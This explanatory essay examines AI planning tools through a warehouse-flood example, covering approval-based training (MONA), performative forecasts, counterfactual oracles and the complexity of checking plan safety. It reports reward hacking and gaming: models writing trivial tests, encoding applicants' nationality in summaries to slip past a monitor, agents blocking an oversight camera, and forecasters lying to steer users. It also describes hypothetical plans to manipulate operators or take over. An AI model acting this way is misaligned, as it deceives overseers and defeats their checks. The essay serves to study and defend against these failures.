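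However, agents learn about failure by failing, which is harmless in a game of Go but could do serious harm in a town. They also don't always use what they observe well. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) found that AI agents had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Feedback also helps only if it includes the effects that matter. Unless somebody had put a sensor in the river, an agent carrying out plan A would keep pumping because it would see the water level in the warehouse falling on schedule.

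## Choosing plans by approval instead of by results

A planner could learn from the ratings of an evaluator who reads each plan before anyone carries it out, rather than from results. If an engineer who knows about the solvent rates plan A badly, the planner can learn to avoid such plans without predicting what happens to the river, though the engineer has to predict it.

### Three scores for one plan

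Suppose the tool models only goal effects and has two versions of plan A. They are identical except that one says "storm drain", which may remind the manager of the leak, and the other says "existing site drainage". With invented numbers, three ways of scoring the plans might give these results:

| Plan | Predicted result if carried out | Predicted result if shown to the manager | Engineer's rating on reading |
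|---|---|---|---|
| A, "storm drain" | Dry for $2,000 | 50% chance of dry for $2,000 | 1 out of 10 |
| A, "existing site drainage" | Dry for $2,000 | 95% chance of dry for $2,000 | 1 out of 10, or 9 if the engineer doesn't ask where it leads |
| B, tankers | Dry for $9,000 | 70% chance of dry for $9,000 | 7 out of 10 |

If the tool scores plans by their results when carried out, the wording doesn't affect the score. If it scores them by what happens after the manager reads them, the vaguer wording scores higher. Only the engineer's rating can rank plan B first, though a careless engineer might be misled by the vaguer wording too. But a planner scored on approval gains nothing from what happens after the rating, such as the manager hiring the pumps or coming back for more advice.

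### Approval-directed agents and supervised steps

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, proposed choosing actions by approval in *Approval directed agents* (2014). In his example, an AI called Arthur estimates how highly its human overseer, Hugh, would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur takes actions itself, but a tool that writes plans could choose among them by the same rule. A later essay, *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, explains the hope that such an AI would avoid lying to its supervisors because they wouldn't want it to lie.

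The rule limits Arthur to actions that look good to both of them. In chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even if it could find better ones. Christiano accepted this drop in performance because he expected mistakes to do less harm. If Hugh is apathetic and barely considers the proposals, Arthur will do careless work, whereas a system with a slightly wrong goal might work against its users and hide the problem.

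Hugh's ratings also have to reflect how bad a mistake would be. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks that a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, Arthur drives across, because crossing is 99 per cent likely to be best. With ratings like these, the tool would choose plan A even if that plan had a 1 per cent chance of contaminating the town's water. Plan A's expected rating would be 0.99 and plan B's 0.01, although plan A's expected cost, including the harm, is $12,000 and plan B's is $9,000. If the engineer rated plans by their total cost instead, plan B would have the higher expected rating.

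In 2022 and 2023, other researchers applied a similar idea to reasoning by rewarding language models for each good step in a solution, instead of only for the final answer. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, point out that this isn't enough if training also gives early steps credit for the final result. The model then learns steps that look good and also lead to a high score, possibly by means nobody wanted. A reader commenting on Farquhar, Lindner and Shah's blog post about the work, also called *MONA*, recalled hearing about a stricter version, without that credit, from Karnofsky. The reader believed Karnofsky had got it from Christiano.

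Rohin Shah, who co-wrote MONA, described a broader option in his 2021 summary of Ngo's debate with Yudkowsky. A system might make effective plans while aiming for properties of the plans themselves, such as deference to the user, instead of outcomes in the world. In Shah's summary, Yudkowsky replied that such systems are possible but hard to build, because these aims tend to weaken the reasoning about consequences that makes plans work. Shah was more hopeful about such measures, including tools that only state plans. He reasoned that such a tool could cause human extinction only if its plans were too complicated for the people carrying them out to foresee the results, so AI would have to be more intelligent before it became that dangerous.

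### How MONA trains a model

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Farquhar and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, designed it for agents. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$ with the highest value of

$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right]$$

where $r$ is the reward for a step, $T$ is the last step and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The sum allows a model to learn to do something now because it makes a high reward possible later. MONA replaces the sum with an overseer's approval:

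$$r^{I}(s_i, a_i) + r^{A}(s_i, a_i)$$

Here $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward and $r^{A}$ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

An agent trained this way can still learn long plans, as long as each step looks useful to the overseer in advance. But training no longer rewards it for setting up a trick that raises its score several steps later. Farquhar and colleagues call such tricks multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means scoring highly in a way the designers wouldn't want.

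### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

The team compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In one, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness but not for coverage. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, Gemini learned to write trivial tests. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. Under MONA, it wrote a program that sorted the list. The MONA model earned less reward in training but did better on thorough tests that the researchers had held back. Under both methods, the researchers had told Gemini to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good to improve. The size of the gain may therefore not carry over to normal training.

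In another environment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that income and expenses gave the right answer 70 per cent of the time and nationality gave it every time. A right answer scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average without using nationality was $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. The model trained with MONA came close to that, while the one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored well above it by hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries. In one summary, it wrote that a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 had a "very low debt-to-income ratio". For an otherwise identical English applicant, it warned of "very little disposable income". A monitor that searched the summaries for signs of nationality almost never found any.

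The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but an agent can block the camera with a box and then push in both. MONA agents pushed in one box, while agents that optimised over many steps learned to block the camera. An agent that always blocked the camera at the start of MONA training learned to stop. Without any approval, agents had to optimise over more steps to complete the task at all, so approval had been providing foresight that agents optimising over fewer steps lacked.

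That foresight has to come from judgement, without looking at the results. In one version of the loan task, the researchers based their approval of a summary on the decision a fixed model made after reading it, and the summaries began to signal nationality again. Farquhar and colleagues expect a similar problem if the overseer relies on a prediction market, where traders bet on what will happen. Traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly forecast a high score without revealing the reason. Likewise, an engineer who approved whichever plan dried the warehouse most cheaply in a simulation would approve plan A.

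### What approval costs

MONA gives up effective strategies when the overseer can't see why they work. In its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to top players and turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have great difficulty learning such a move. MONA can still surpass its overseer, however. They prove that if approval measures how well an expert could do from the situation each action leads to, MONA does at least as well as the expert, because it picks the best action for the expert to continue from.

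The researchers designed all three environments to have a way to cheat, so the results are weak evidence of how much MONA would lose on ordinary tasks. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for 2025 systems, where they thought developers could usually detect and fix reward hacking. They also don't guarantee that a model trained with MONA won't pursue a long scheme for reasons that training didn't reward.

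How much MONA helps a planning tool depends largely on what counts as a step. MONA doesn't prevent tricks within a single step, such as code that looks up the expected answer to each test. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making steps no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. A tool that produces a complete plan takes one very large step. Its designers could have the engineer approve the plan piece by piece, but hiring a pump and running a hose to a drain would each look harmless to an engineer who doesn't ask where the water goes next.

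Real overseers are also less reliable than the simulated one in Camera Dropbox. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the simulated overseer with simple statistical models trained to tell intended behaviour from cheating. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time. In data released with the original study, MONA with perfect approval did the task 99.9 per cent of the time, and ordinary reinforcement learning cheated 91.5 per cent of the time. Heath trained agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most versions only once. As Heath notes, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat, so this result is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

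### Approving a summary

People who approve a plan after reading a summary may not know what they have approved. In *Tools versus agents*, Stuart Armstrong expects a superintelligent tool's most efficient plans to be actions like funding a particular laboratory or typing a long sequence of commands. Nobody could judge these without an explanation, so he concludes that "the summary ability is nearly the entirety of the problem". If the tool ranks its plans by whether people in the future would agree that the summary was good, the top plan might be to turn the tool into an agent that takes over the world and rewires people's minds so that they agree.

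Armstrong adds that people can't solve this by choosing the best from a list of summaries, because they don't know what each one describes. They could practise on toy problems and check some summaries against the full plans, but he doubts this would be enough for plans that affect humanity's whole future. A commenter objected that Armstrong was assuming people couldn't follow the tool's reasoning. His point hardly applies to GPT-5's cloning procedures, which biologists could read in full, but it applies much more to a plan that runs to thousands of pages.

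Yudkowsky's 2012 reply to Karnofsky adapts an example from a reader's comment in which a program's answer itself causes harm. A patient asks the program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. It replies that the patient will soon die, that nothing can prevent this and that the forecast is 99.999 per cent reliable. The patient then commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost, so the answer succeeds by the program's measure. Requiring accurate forecasts wouldn't help, because the patient's reaction makes this one come true.

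This answer does well only if the program scores the effects of showing it to the patient. It contains no treatment, so it would do badly if the program scored the predicted results of carrying it out. A competent doctor asked to approve it before the patient saw it would refuse.

### Whether correction teaches a planner to please its readers

Participants in an online discussion disagreed about whether separating planning from execution achieves much. A sceptic argued that people who carry out an AI's plans are part of its equipment, much like robot arms. A defender imagined an operator who asks for a plan to make as many paperclips as possible and finds that step 1 is to manipulate the operator. The operator would stop reading and not carry out the plan. The sceptic answered that a competent AI would foresee this and wouldn't propose a plan that fails once somebody reads it.

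The defender replied that a tool might score plans only by what would happen if they were carried out. The sceptic agreed that a newly built tool might do this. But people will correct the tool when they see manipulative plans, and the sceptic expected these corrections to have the same effect as scoring plans by what would happen if people saw them. The defender remained unconvinced.

A calculation supports part of each view. Suppose 100 plans include eight with obvious dangers and two with subtle ones. Each round of correction replaces 80 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second with safe plans. After two rounds, about 0.3 obviously dangerous plans and 1.6 subtly dangerous ones remain. The plans are much safer overall, but more than 80 per cent of the remaining dangerous ones are subtly dangerous, so further reviews will catch a smaller share of them. This happens even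 if the planner has no information about its readers. The result is worse if a hidden danger makes a plan more attractive. Plan A is cheap because it ignores the solvent, so reviewers who reward low prices and overlook the solvent will make such plans more common.

### Planners that don't model their readers

A planner with no model of its readers, like the proposed "Ivory Tower AI", can't deliberately choose the answer that drives the patient to suicide or the wording most likely to win over the manager. Armstrong's objection still applies, because a badly designed summary can leave out a danger even when the planner isn't trying to persuade anyone. Repeated correction can also favour plans with dangers that reviewers miss, and an evaluator can approve an honest plan without noticing the harm it would cause.

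Training on approval makes it hard to keep a planner from learning about its readers. Arthur works by predicting Hugh's ratings, and a model trained on ratings scores better if it learns what its raters like. One critic of Christiano's proposal warned that a search for the action with the highest rating might find a description that brainwashes Hugh. One reply was that this is a danger when Hugh rates whole sequences of actions, but much less of one when he rates a single small action at a time. Planning tools, however, produce whole sequences. Christiano also suggested asking how Hugh would rate an action if Arthur hadn't taken it, so that the action couldn't change the rating. That doesn't help if reading the description changes Hugh's mind.

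Designers can avoid much of this by keeping approval out of the planner's training. The tool could propose five plans, scored by their predicted results, and an engineer could choose one without sending any ratings back. The engineer might still miss a danger, especially if the plans are hard to judge, but nobody would have trained the tool to produce plans that engineers approve.

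## Predicting the world with the plan adopted or without it

A tool that scores five plans by their predicted results has to predict five outcomes, at most one of which will happen. Each prediction also depends on what the tool assumes people will do with the plan. For plan A, the tool could predict what happens if the manager carries it out, if the manager reads it and then decides, or if nobody ever sees it. A tool that predicts one of these when its user needs another can give bad advice even if its prediction is accurate.

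### Carrying out a plan and hearing that someone did

Suppose the tool learns from records of 1,000 flooded warehouses (the numbers here are invented). Solvent had leaked into the water in 50 of them. In 45 of those, the managers smelled it and called for tankers. The other 955 managers, including five who had missed the solvent, pumped the water into a drain. Pumping polluted a river in 5 of those 955 cases, or about 0.5 per cent. At that risk, plan A beats the tankers even after the tool counts the expected harm.

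Half a per cent is the right figure for a manager who has sniffed the water and noticed nothing. But if the manager skips that check because the tool has recommended pumping, the risk is 5 per cent, since 50 of the 1,000 warehouses had solvent in the water. At $1 million for each polluted river, plan A then costs $52,000 on average. In symbols,

$$P(\text{polluted} \mid \text{pumped}) = \tfrac{5}{955} \approx 0.005, \qquad P(\text{polluted} \mid do(\text{pumped})) = \tfrac{50}{1000} = 0.05$$

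The probability without the *do* is conditional, meaning the share of polluted rivers among the cases where somebody chose to pump. The *do* marks an intervention, in which somebody pumps regardless of how the water smells. Conditioning on a plan's adoption misleads when people's reasons for adopting it are related to how it turns out. These managers pumped because the water seemed clean, so their pumping is evidence of clean water, but telling another manager to pump doesn't make the water cleaner.

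If the tool recommended plan A to all 1,000 managers and they went on checking as before, five rivers (0.5 per cent) would be polluted. This forecast for publishing the plan depends on whether the managers keep checking. If they stopped because the figure was so low, the risk would rise towards 5 per cent and the forecast would be wrong.

Language models may make the same kind of inference from a prompt. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) consider a model that is told that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area. With little information about him, the model might infer that he wanted to go home to his family, but with much more, including the fact that he grew up in the Bay Area, it might infer that there had been an earthquake. A model that continues a story about a manager pumping flood water into a drain may likewise infer that somebody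 had tested the water.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. A bank that considers a borrower risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default. Traffic forecasts change which roads drivers take.

A newspaper's forecast of a bank run shows how this works. Suppose that if the newspaper publishes a probability $p$ that depositors will rush to withdraw their money, the true probability becomes

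$$f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p$$

If a newspaper prints no forecast, the chance of a bank run is 0.1. If it prints 0.1, the forecast frightens some depositors and the chance rises to 0.18. If it then prints a correction to 0.18, the chance rises to 0.244. A forecast $p$ is self-consistent if it is still correct after publication, which requires $p = 0.1 + 0.8p$. The only solution is 0.5. So 0.1 is correct if the newspaper prints nothing and 0.5 is correct if it prints 0.5, but printing 0.5 makes a run five times as likely.

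Each correction closes a fifth of the remaining gap to 0.5. Perdomo and colleagues studied the equivalent process in machine learning, in which developers keep retraining a model on data that its predictions have affected. They proved that under certain conditions, including that people don't react too strongly to the predictions, the process settles on a model that best fits the data that results from its use.

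Depositors may not respond in a straight line. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example with a curve:

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9)$$

The part after the minus sign is zero when $p$ is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so all three forecasts are self-consistent, but 0.6 is unstable. If the newspaper prints 0.5, the true chance is about 0.48, and repeated corrections bring the forecast down to 0.1. If it prints 0.7, the true chance is about 0.72, and corrections take the forecast up to 0.9. The bank will probably survive a forecast of 0.1 and probably fail after one of 0.9, but both forecasts would be exactly right, so the newspaper can't choose between them on accuracy.

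### What scoring rewards

Developers often train forecasters with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the best expected score to a forecaster that reports its true belief, provided the report doesn't affect the outcome. A common one penalises the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0. With the curved response, forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 both get an average penalty of 0.09. The forecaster can reduce this to 0.054 by announcing that a run is certain, because the announcement raises the true chance of a run to 0.946. With the straight-line response, the only self-consistent forecast, 0.5, gets the highest average penalty, 0.25, while a forecast of 0 or 1 gets 0.1.

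Oesterheld and colleagues proved that such conflicts are normal. Under fairly mild assumptions, and leaving aside forecasts of complete certainty, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never self-consistent. For questions with two possible answers, they found scoring rules that keep the error as small as anyone likes, but these rules are impractical because they make accuracy enormously more important at some probabilities than at others. For questions with three or more answers, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

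They also describe training methods that move the forecast towards the outcome without rewarding the forecaster for changing the outcome. These methods lead to self-consistent forecasts, but if there are several, the starting point of training determines which one is reached. In the curved example, a forecaster that starts at 0.5 ends at 0.1, and one that starts at 0.7 ends at 0.9.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, regards this freedom as the main danger, because a capable system might learn to choose whichever answer leads to a world it favours. He accepts that forecasts influence people, since that is why people ask for them. He proposes that the system report a range that a rule fixes in advance. For simple questions, the range runs from the probability with no forecast to the self-consistent value reached by repeated corrections. For the straight-line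 bank run, it would be 0.1 to 0.5.

With the curved response, if the chance without a forecast is 0.1, Heitzig's basic rule gives only 0.1, even though a forecast of 0.9 would also prove correct. A variant that includes every self-consistent value gives a range of 0.1 to 0.9, which is of little use to a depositor.

### Accurate forecasts in medicine

A forecast can also come true because it stops people from trying something better. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) raises this problem for medicine. Suppose few frail patients with a certain illness had intensive treatment in the past, and a model learns from their records that 20 per cent survive. A hospital then reserves intensive treatment for patients whose predicted chance of survival is above 30 per cent. The frail patients don't get it and 20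 per cent of them survive, so the model looks accurate, even though intensive treatment might have saved half of them.

The model predicts what will happen to a patient under the hospital's usual practice, but a doctor writing a treatment plan needs to know what would happen if the patient got the treatment. The hospital's new records can't reveal the difference because they include no frail patients who were treated intensively. A later overview, also called *Performative Prediction* (2023), compares such models to echo chambers because the data they produce never contradict them, even if a better model exists. A trial that gave intensive treatment to randomly chosen frail patients could reveal the mistake.

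Researchers face the same obstacle when they try to measure how much harm these forecasts do. Perdomo and colleagues used a real data set in their test but simulated people's reactions to the predictions.

### An oracle that expects no readers

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, wanted an oracle, or confined question-answerer, that would gain nothing by manipulating its readers. Their counterfactual oracle works like this:

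1. A person asks about something measurable, such as a company's profit next year.
2. The oracle produces an answer, which nobody reads yet.
3. A random device decides whether to hide the answer. It does so rarely, and Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero. Only then do people read the answer.
5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the result and rewards the oracle with a proper scoring rule.

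The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads it. In the straight-line bank run example, it would answer 0.1, but once the newspaper printed that answer, the true chance of a run would be 0.18.

Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this gap by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the forecast. If a company would have made 6 without a published forecast, the network learned to predict 6, but publishing that forecast raised the profit to 7.8. Only a forecast of 10.5 would have come true once published. The network's error fell to zero when nobody read its forecasts but stayed well above zero when people did.

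A counterfactual oracle is well suited to giving warnings because it predicts what would happen if nobody heard them. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, a 2021 paper that describes a variant of the oracle, points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out false because somebody acts on them.

It can't rate a plan in the same way, because a plan has its intended effect only if somebody follows it. Let $F$ be how dry the warehouse is after a week, $E$ an erasure and $o$ the oracle's answer. Since nobody reads the answer during an erasure,

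$$\mathbb{E}[F \mid E, o] = \mathbb{E}[F \mid E] \quad \text{for every } o$$

This equation removes the reward for manipulation, but it also makes the result the same whatever the oracle writes, even nonsense. Scoring the oracle on that result would therefore not reward good plans over bad ones.

People can instead choose the plan themselves and ask the oracle to forecast its results. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment when the oracle's answer is erased. For plan A, this would mean sometimes pumping solvent into the river just to score the oracle's forecast.

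Their other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can recommend a course of action because people do read its answers, but it has to choose from a short list that people have already judged safe. To find the best research project, for instance, people could fund the oracle's pick and another project chosen at random, then reward the oracle for the difference in results. Safety depends on how well people check the list, so somebody would have to notice the solvent before putting plan A on it.

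Other researchers have proposed asking an AI to forecast what would happen if nobody read its forecast. Bengio and colleagues suggested asking their Scientist AI what would happen if its output had no influence, and having a second copy judge whether revealing the answer might do harm. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that this would work with a language model. People rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so a model that has to assume they did may infer that something strange has happened, such as a deceptive AI taking over. Other AI systems might also anticipate the forecast and act on it, even if no person reads it. Heitzig objects that someone who has read the answer is no longer in the world it describes.

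### One forecast for each plan

A planning tool can avoid some of these problems by making a separate forecast for each thing people might do. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, illustrate this with Covid-19. Suppose officials impose social distancing if a forecast puts the chance of many cases above one half, and distancing always works. A high forecast then leads to few cases and a low one leads to many, so no single forecast can be correct. But separate forecasts of many cases without distancing and few cases with it are correct whatever the officials do.

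This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the choice it informs. A forecast of plan A's results meets this condition if it influences whether the manager pumps but not how carefully they pump. The forecast must also predict the effect of the intervention, or it will repeat the mistake about managers who had smelled the water.

The remaining difficulty is that people can check only the forecast for the plan they choose. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from a 2010 paper by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. One plan has a 50 per cent chance of success and another has 25 per cent. If the forecaster reports both honestly, the user picks the better plan, and the average squared-error penalty is 0.25. If the forecaster claims that the better plan has only a 20 per cent chance, the user picks the worse one. The forecast for that plan is true, and the average penalty falls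 to about 0.19 because the worse plan's result is easier to predict. Nobody discovers the lie, because nobody tries the better plan.

Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- **Choosing at random.** If the user sometimes tries every plan, lies about any of them eventually cost the forecaster something. For the warehouse manager, this would include sometimes trying plan A.
- **Paying for good outcomes.** Boeken and colleagues show that a forecaster has reason to be honest about the chosen plan if its reward depends mainly on how good the outcome is for the user, with a small bonus for accuracy. The user must then put a number on every outcome, including a poisoned river.
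- **Competition.** Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, scores two or more forecasters by how much each beats the others. Steering the user to a predictable plan makes the task easier for all of them, so none gains an advantage.

Hudson proved that competition between forecasters leads the user to the best plan if they all know the true probabilities. He tested this in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models trained without competition became more accurate about the actions the simulated user chose but less accurate about the others, and the user's results stopped improving sooner. Real forecasters might share the same gaps in knowledge. For example, two tools with no record of the solvent would both predict that plan A is safe, and neither would gain by disagreeing.

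### What to compare a plan with

Even a correct forecast of what happens if the manager carries out a plan doesn't settle how much of the harm to blame on the plan. That requires a baseline, the course of events with which a plan's effects are compared. If $H$ is the amount of harm, the plan's own contribution is

$$\mathbb{E}[H \mid do(\text{plan})] - \mathbb{E}[H \mid do(\text{baseline})]$$

One possible baseline is the starting state, which assumes the world would otherwise stay the same. Another is what would happen if nobody did anything throughout. A stepwise baseline compares each step of the plan with doing nothing from that point on.

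These give different answers if the flood water is seeping into the ground. Suppose the water contains 100 litres of solvent, of which 60 will reach the river if everyone leaves it alone. Plan A puts all 100 litres in the river. Under plan B, 10 litres seep out before the tankers remove the other 90. Under a dishonest version of plan B, the drivers tip 50 of those 90 litres into the river to save on disposal.

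| Baseline | Plan A | Plan B | Plan B with tipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 100 litres added | 10 added | 60 added |
| Doing nothing throughout | 40 added | 50 prevented | No change |
| Doing nothing from each step on | Pumping adds 40 | Loading prevents 50 | Loading prevents 50, then tipping adds 50 |

Measuring against the starting state counts against plan B the 10 litres that seeped out before anyone could stop them. Measuring against doing nothing throughout corrects this but misses the tipping, because the drivers only put back what they had kept out. The stepwise baseline catches the tipping because, once the solvent is in the tankers, doing nothing would leave it there.

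Under the stepwise baseline, plan A still receives no penalty for 60 of its 100 litres. If all the solvent were going to seep into the river anyway, plan A would receive no penalty at all, even if tankers were waiting outside. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), a paper on training agents to avoid side effects, acknowledges that an agent receives no penalty for damage that would also have happened if it had done nothing. The paper suggests comparing actions with a more sensible default, such as following the road when driving, but notes that it is hard to define one that suits every task. For the warehouse, the default might be to call for tankers.

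The manager might have thought of pumping without the tool's help, so "nobody sees the plan" is a different baseline from "nobody does anything". *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* proposes a guardrail that withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm too much compared with giving no answer. In the straight-line bank run, printing a forecast of 0.5 raises the odds of a run from 1:9 to 1:1, which increases the log-odds by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. A guardrail with a threshold of 1 would block the forecast. But if the manager was going to pump the water into the drain anyway, releasing plan A would not raise the odds of poisoning the town, and the guardrail would allow it.

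The manager can choose between plans A and B without settling on a baseline, because plan A puts 90 more litres of solvent in the river than plan B whether the baseline is the starting state or doing nothing throughout. The baseline matters more when the tool has to decide whether a plan is too harmful to propose. If its limit is 50 litres, the tool rejects plan A when the baseline is the starting state but accepts it when the baseline is doing nothing.

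## Whether checking a plan's safety is easier than writing a good plan

If a tool's designers can't decide how much harm should rule out a plan, they can leave that decision to a checker, such as the engineer who samples the flood water. This only helps if the engineer can judge plans they couldn't have written. Computer scientists have proved that checking whether a plan works is often much easier than finding one that works, but their results on checking whether a plan is safe are less encouraging.

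### Finding a plan and following one

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, studied problems like the truck's journey from Paris to London, in which a list of facts describes the world and actions change the list. He proved that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and most computer scientists believe that no fast method can solve them all, though nobody has proved it.

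Bylander describes a procedure that uses little memory but can take a very long time. Suppose a computer has to find out whether any plan of up to 1,024 steps leads from the start to the goal. It tries every possible set of facts as a halfway point, and checks whether up to 512 steps can lead from the start to that point and up to 512 more can lead from there to the goal. It does each of these checks the same way, by splitting the steps in half again. The computer only has to store about ten halfway points at once, but it may have to try an enormous number of them.

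Checking an existing plan is much simpler than writing one. The computer goes through the actions in order, checks that each one's preconditions hold, and updates the facts. A plan with twice as many steps takes about twice as long to check. In the 2025 tests by Corrêa and colleagues, the best classical planner failed to solve 126 of the 360 problems, but a simple program could check any plan that a language model wrote for them.

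However, plans can be extremely long. For example, a plan might need to turn on a row of 20 switches that all start off. An operator can turn on a switch only when every switch to its right is on, and doing so turns all of those off. The switches therefore count up in binary, and turning them all on takes 1,048,575 steps. As *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS$_{1}^{1}$* (2026) points out, a planner needs exponential time just to write out plans like this, and a checker would need the same to read them.

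Few users want a plan with a million steps, so it helps to know how hard planning is when length is limited. *On the Computational Complexity of Plan Verification, (Bounded) Plan-Optimality Verification* (Lin, Olz and colleagues, 2024) lists results for this case. If plans can't be much longer than the description of the problem, deciding whether one exists is NP-complete. NP contains the problems whose solutions are quick to check, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest of these. Sudoku on very large grids is an example.

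These results describe the worst cases. Bylander found that a slightly modified version of block stacking is easy, because moving every block to the table first, as Gemini often did, always works. Checking can also be hard if the user wants to know more than whether a plan works. To confirm that a plan is the shortest possible, a checker has to rule out every shorter one. Lin, Olz and colleagues show that this is about as hard as finding a plan of limited length.

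### Every possible starting point

If the tool's list of facts includes "the flood water is clean", a step-by-step check of plan A will find that the river stays clean. But a plan is safe only if it avoids serious harm in every situation that might be the real one.

*A Logic Programming Approach to Knowledge-State Planning* calls a plan "optimistic" if it works from at least one possible starting situation and "secure" if it works from all of them. In one of its examples, one of several packages contains a bomb, and dunking that package in a toilet disarms the bomb. Dunking just one package is an optimistic plan, while dunking all of them is secure. If every dunking clogs the toilet, a secure plan for five packages has nine steps: five dunkings with a flush between each. If the goal includes keeping the river clean, plan A is optimistic but not secure.

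Suppose nobody knows 20 yes-or-no facts about the warehouse, such as whether solvent has leaked, whether the drain leads to the river and whether the drain's filter works. These facts can combine in $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, ways. A computer that simulated the plan once for each combination, at a thousandth of a second each, would finish in about 17 minutes. With 40 unknown facts, it would need about 35 years.

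Cleverer methods don't always avoid this growth. In well-behaved cases, checking that a plan is secure is co-NP-complete, which means that deciding whether a plan can go wrong is NP-complete. A critic can prove that a plan is dangerous by naming one situation in which it goes wrong, and anyone can confirm this quickly by simulating that situation. Nobody knows a general way to write an equally short proof that a plan is safe, and most computer scientists doubt that there is one.

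Planners face the same difficulty if they have to write secure plans themselves. Rintanen (2004) explains in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* that a planner that can't observe the world has to track the set of situations that might be real. With 20 facts there are about a million situations, but the number of possible sets of situations has 315,653 digits. Deciding whether a secure plan exists can then require exponential memory as well as exponential time. Allowing the plan to branch on a few observations makes the problem even harder. So checking a secure plan is easier than writing one.

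The separation reply needs a different comparison, because the planner writes only for the expected situation and the checker handles the other million situations. For plans of limited length, the planner's problem is then NP-complete and the checker's is co-NP-complete, so a fast method for either would give a fast method for the other. In the worst case, complexity theory therefore gives no reason to think checking safety is easier than writing a good plan.

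Real problems may be easier to check than the worst case. *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width* (Palacios and Geffner, 2014) shows that a checker can often ignore most combinations. How many it can ignore depends on the problem's "width", roughly the number of unknowns a planner has to consider together. In the warehouse, the danger to the town depends on three facts together: the solvent, the route of the drain and the filter. If no danger depends on more than three of the 20 unknowns, a checker has to consider 1,140 groups of three, each with eight combinations, or 9,120 combinations in all. Palacios and Geffner found that most of the standard test problems have a small width. Using this shortcut to check safety requires knowing which facts can combine to cause harm.

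### Chance and approved procedures

Actions can also have uncertain effects. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, give the example of building a sandcastle. Digging a moat works half the time. Building the castle works half the time with a moat and a quarter of the time without one. The plan "dig, then build" therefore succeeds with probability

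$$\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac14 = \tfrac38$$

A checker has to account for every way the plan could turn out, and the number of ways can double with each step. Littman and colleagues proved that evaluating a sequence of actions is PP-complete, meaning it is as hard as deciding whether most of an enormous number of possibilities meet some condition. Finding a good sequence is harder, because the planner has to search for one as well as evaluate it.

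People usually get around this by simulating a sample of outcomes, which works well for common events but poorly for rare disasters. If a plan has a 1 per cent chance of poisoning the town, 300 simulated runs would still include no poisoning about 5 per cent of the time.

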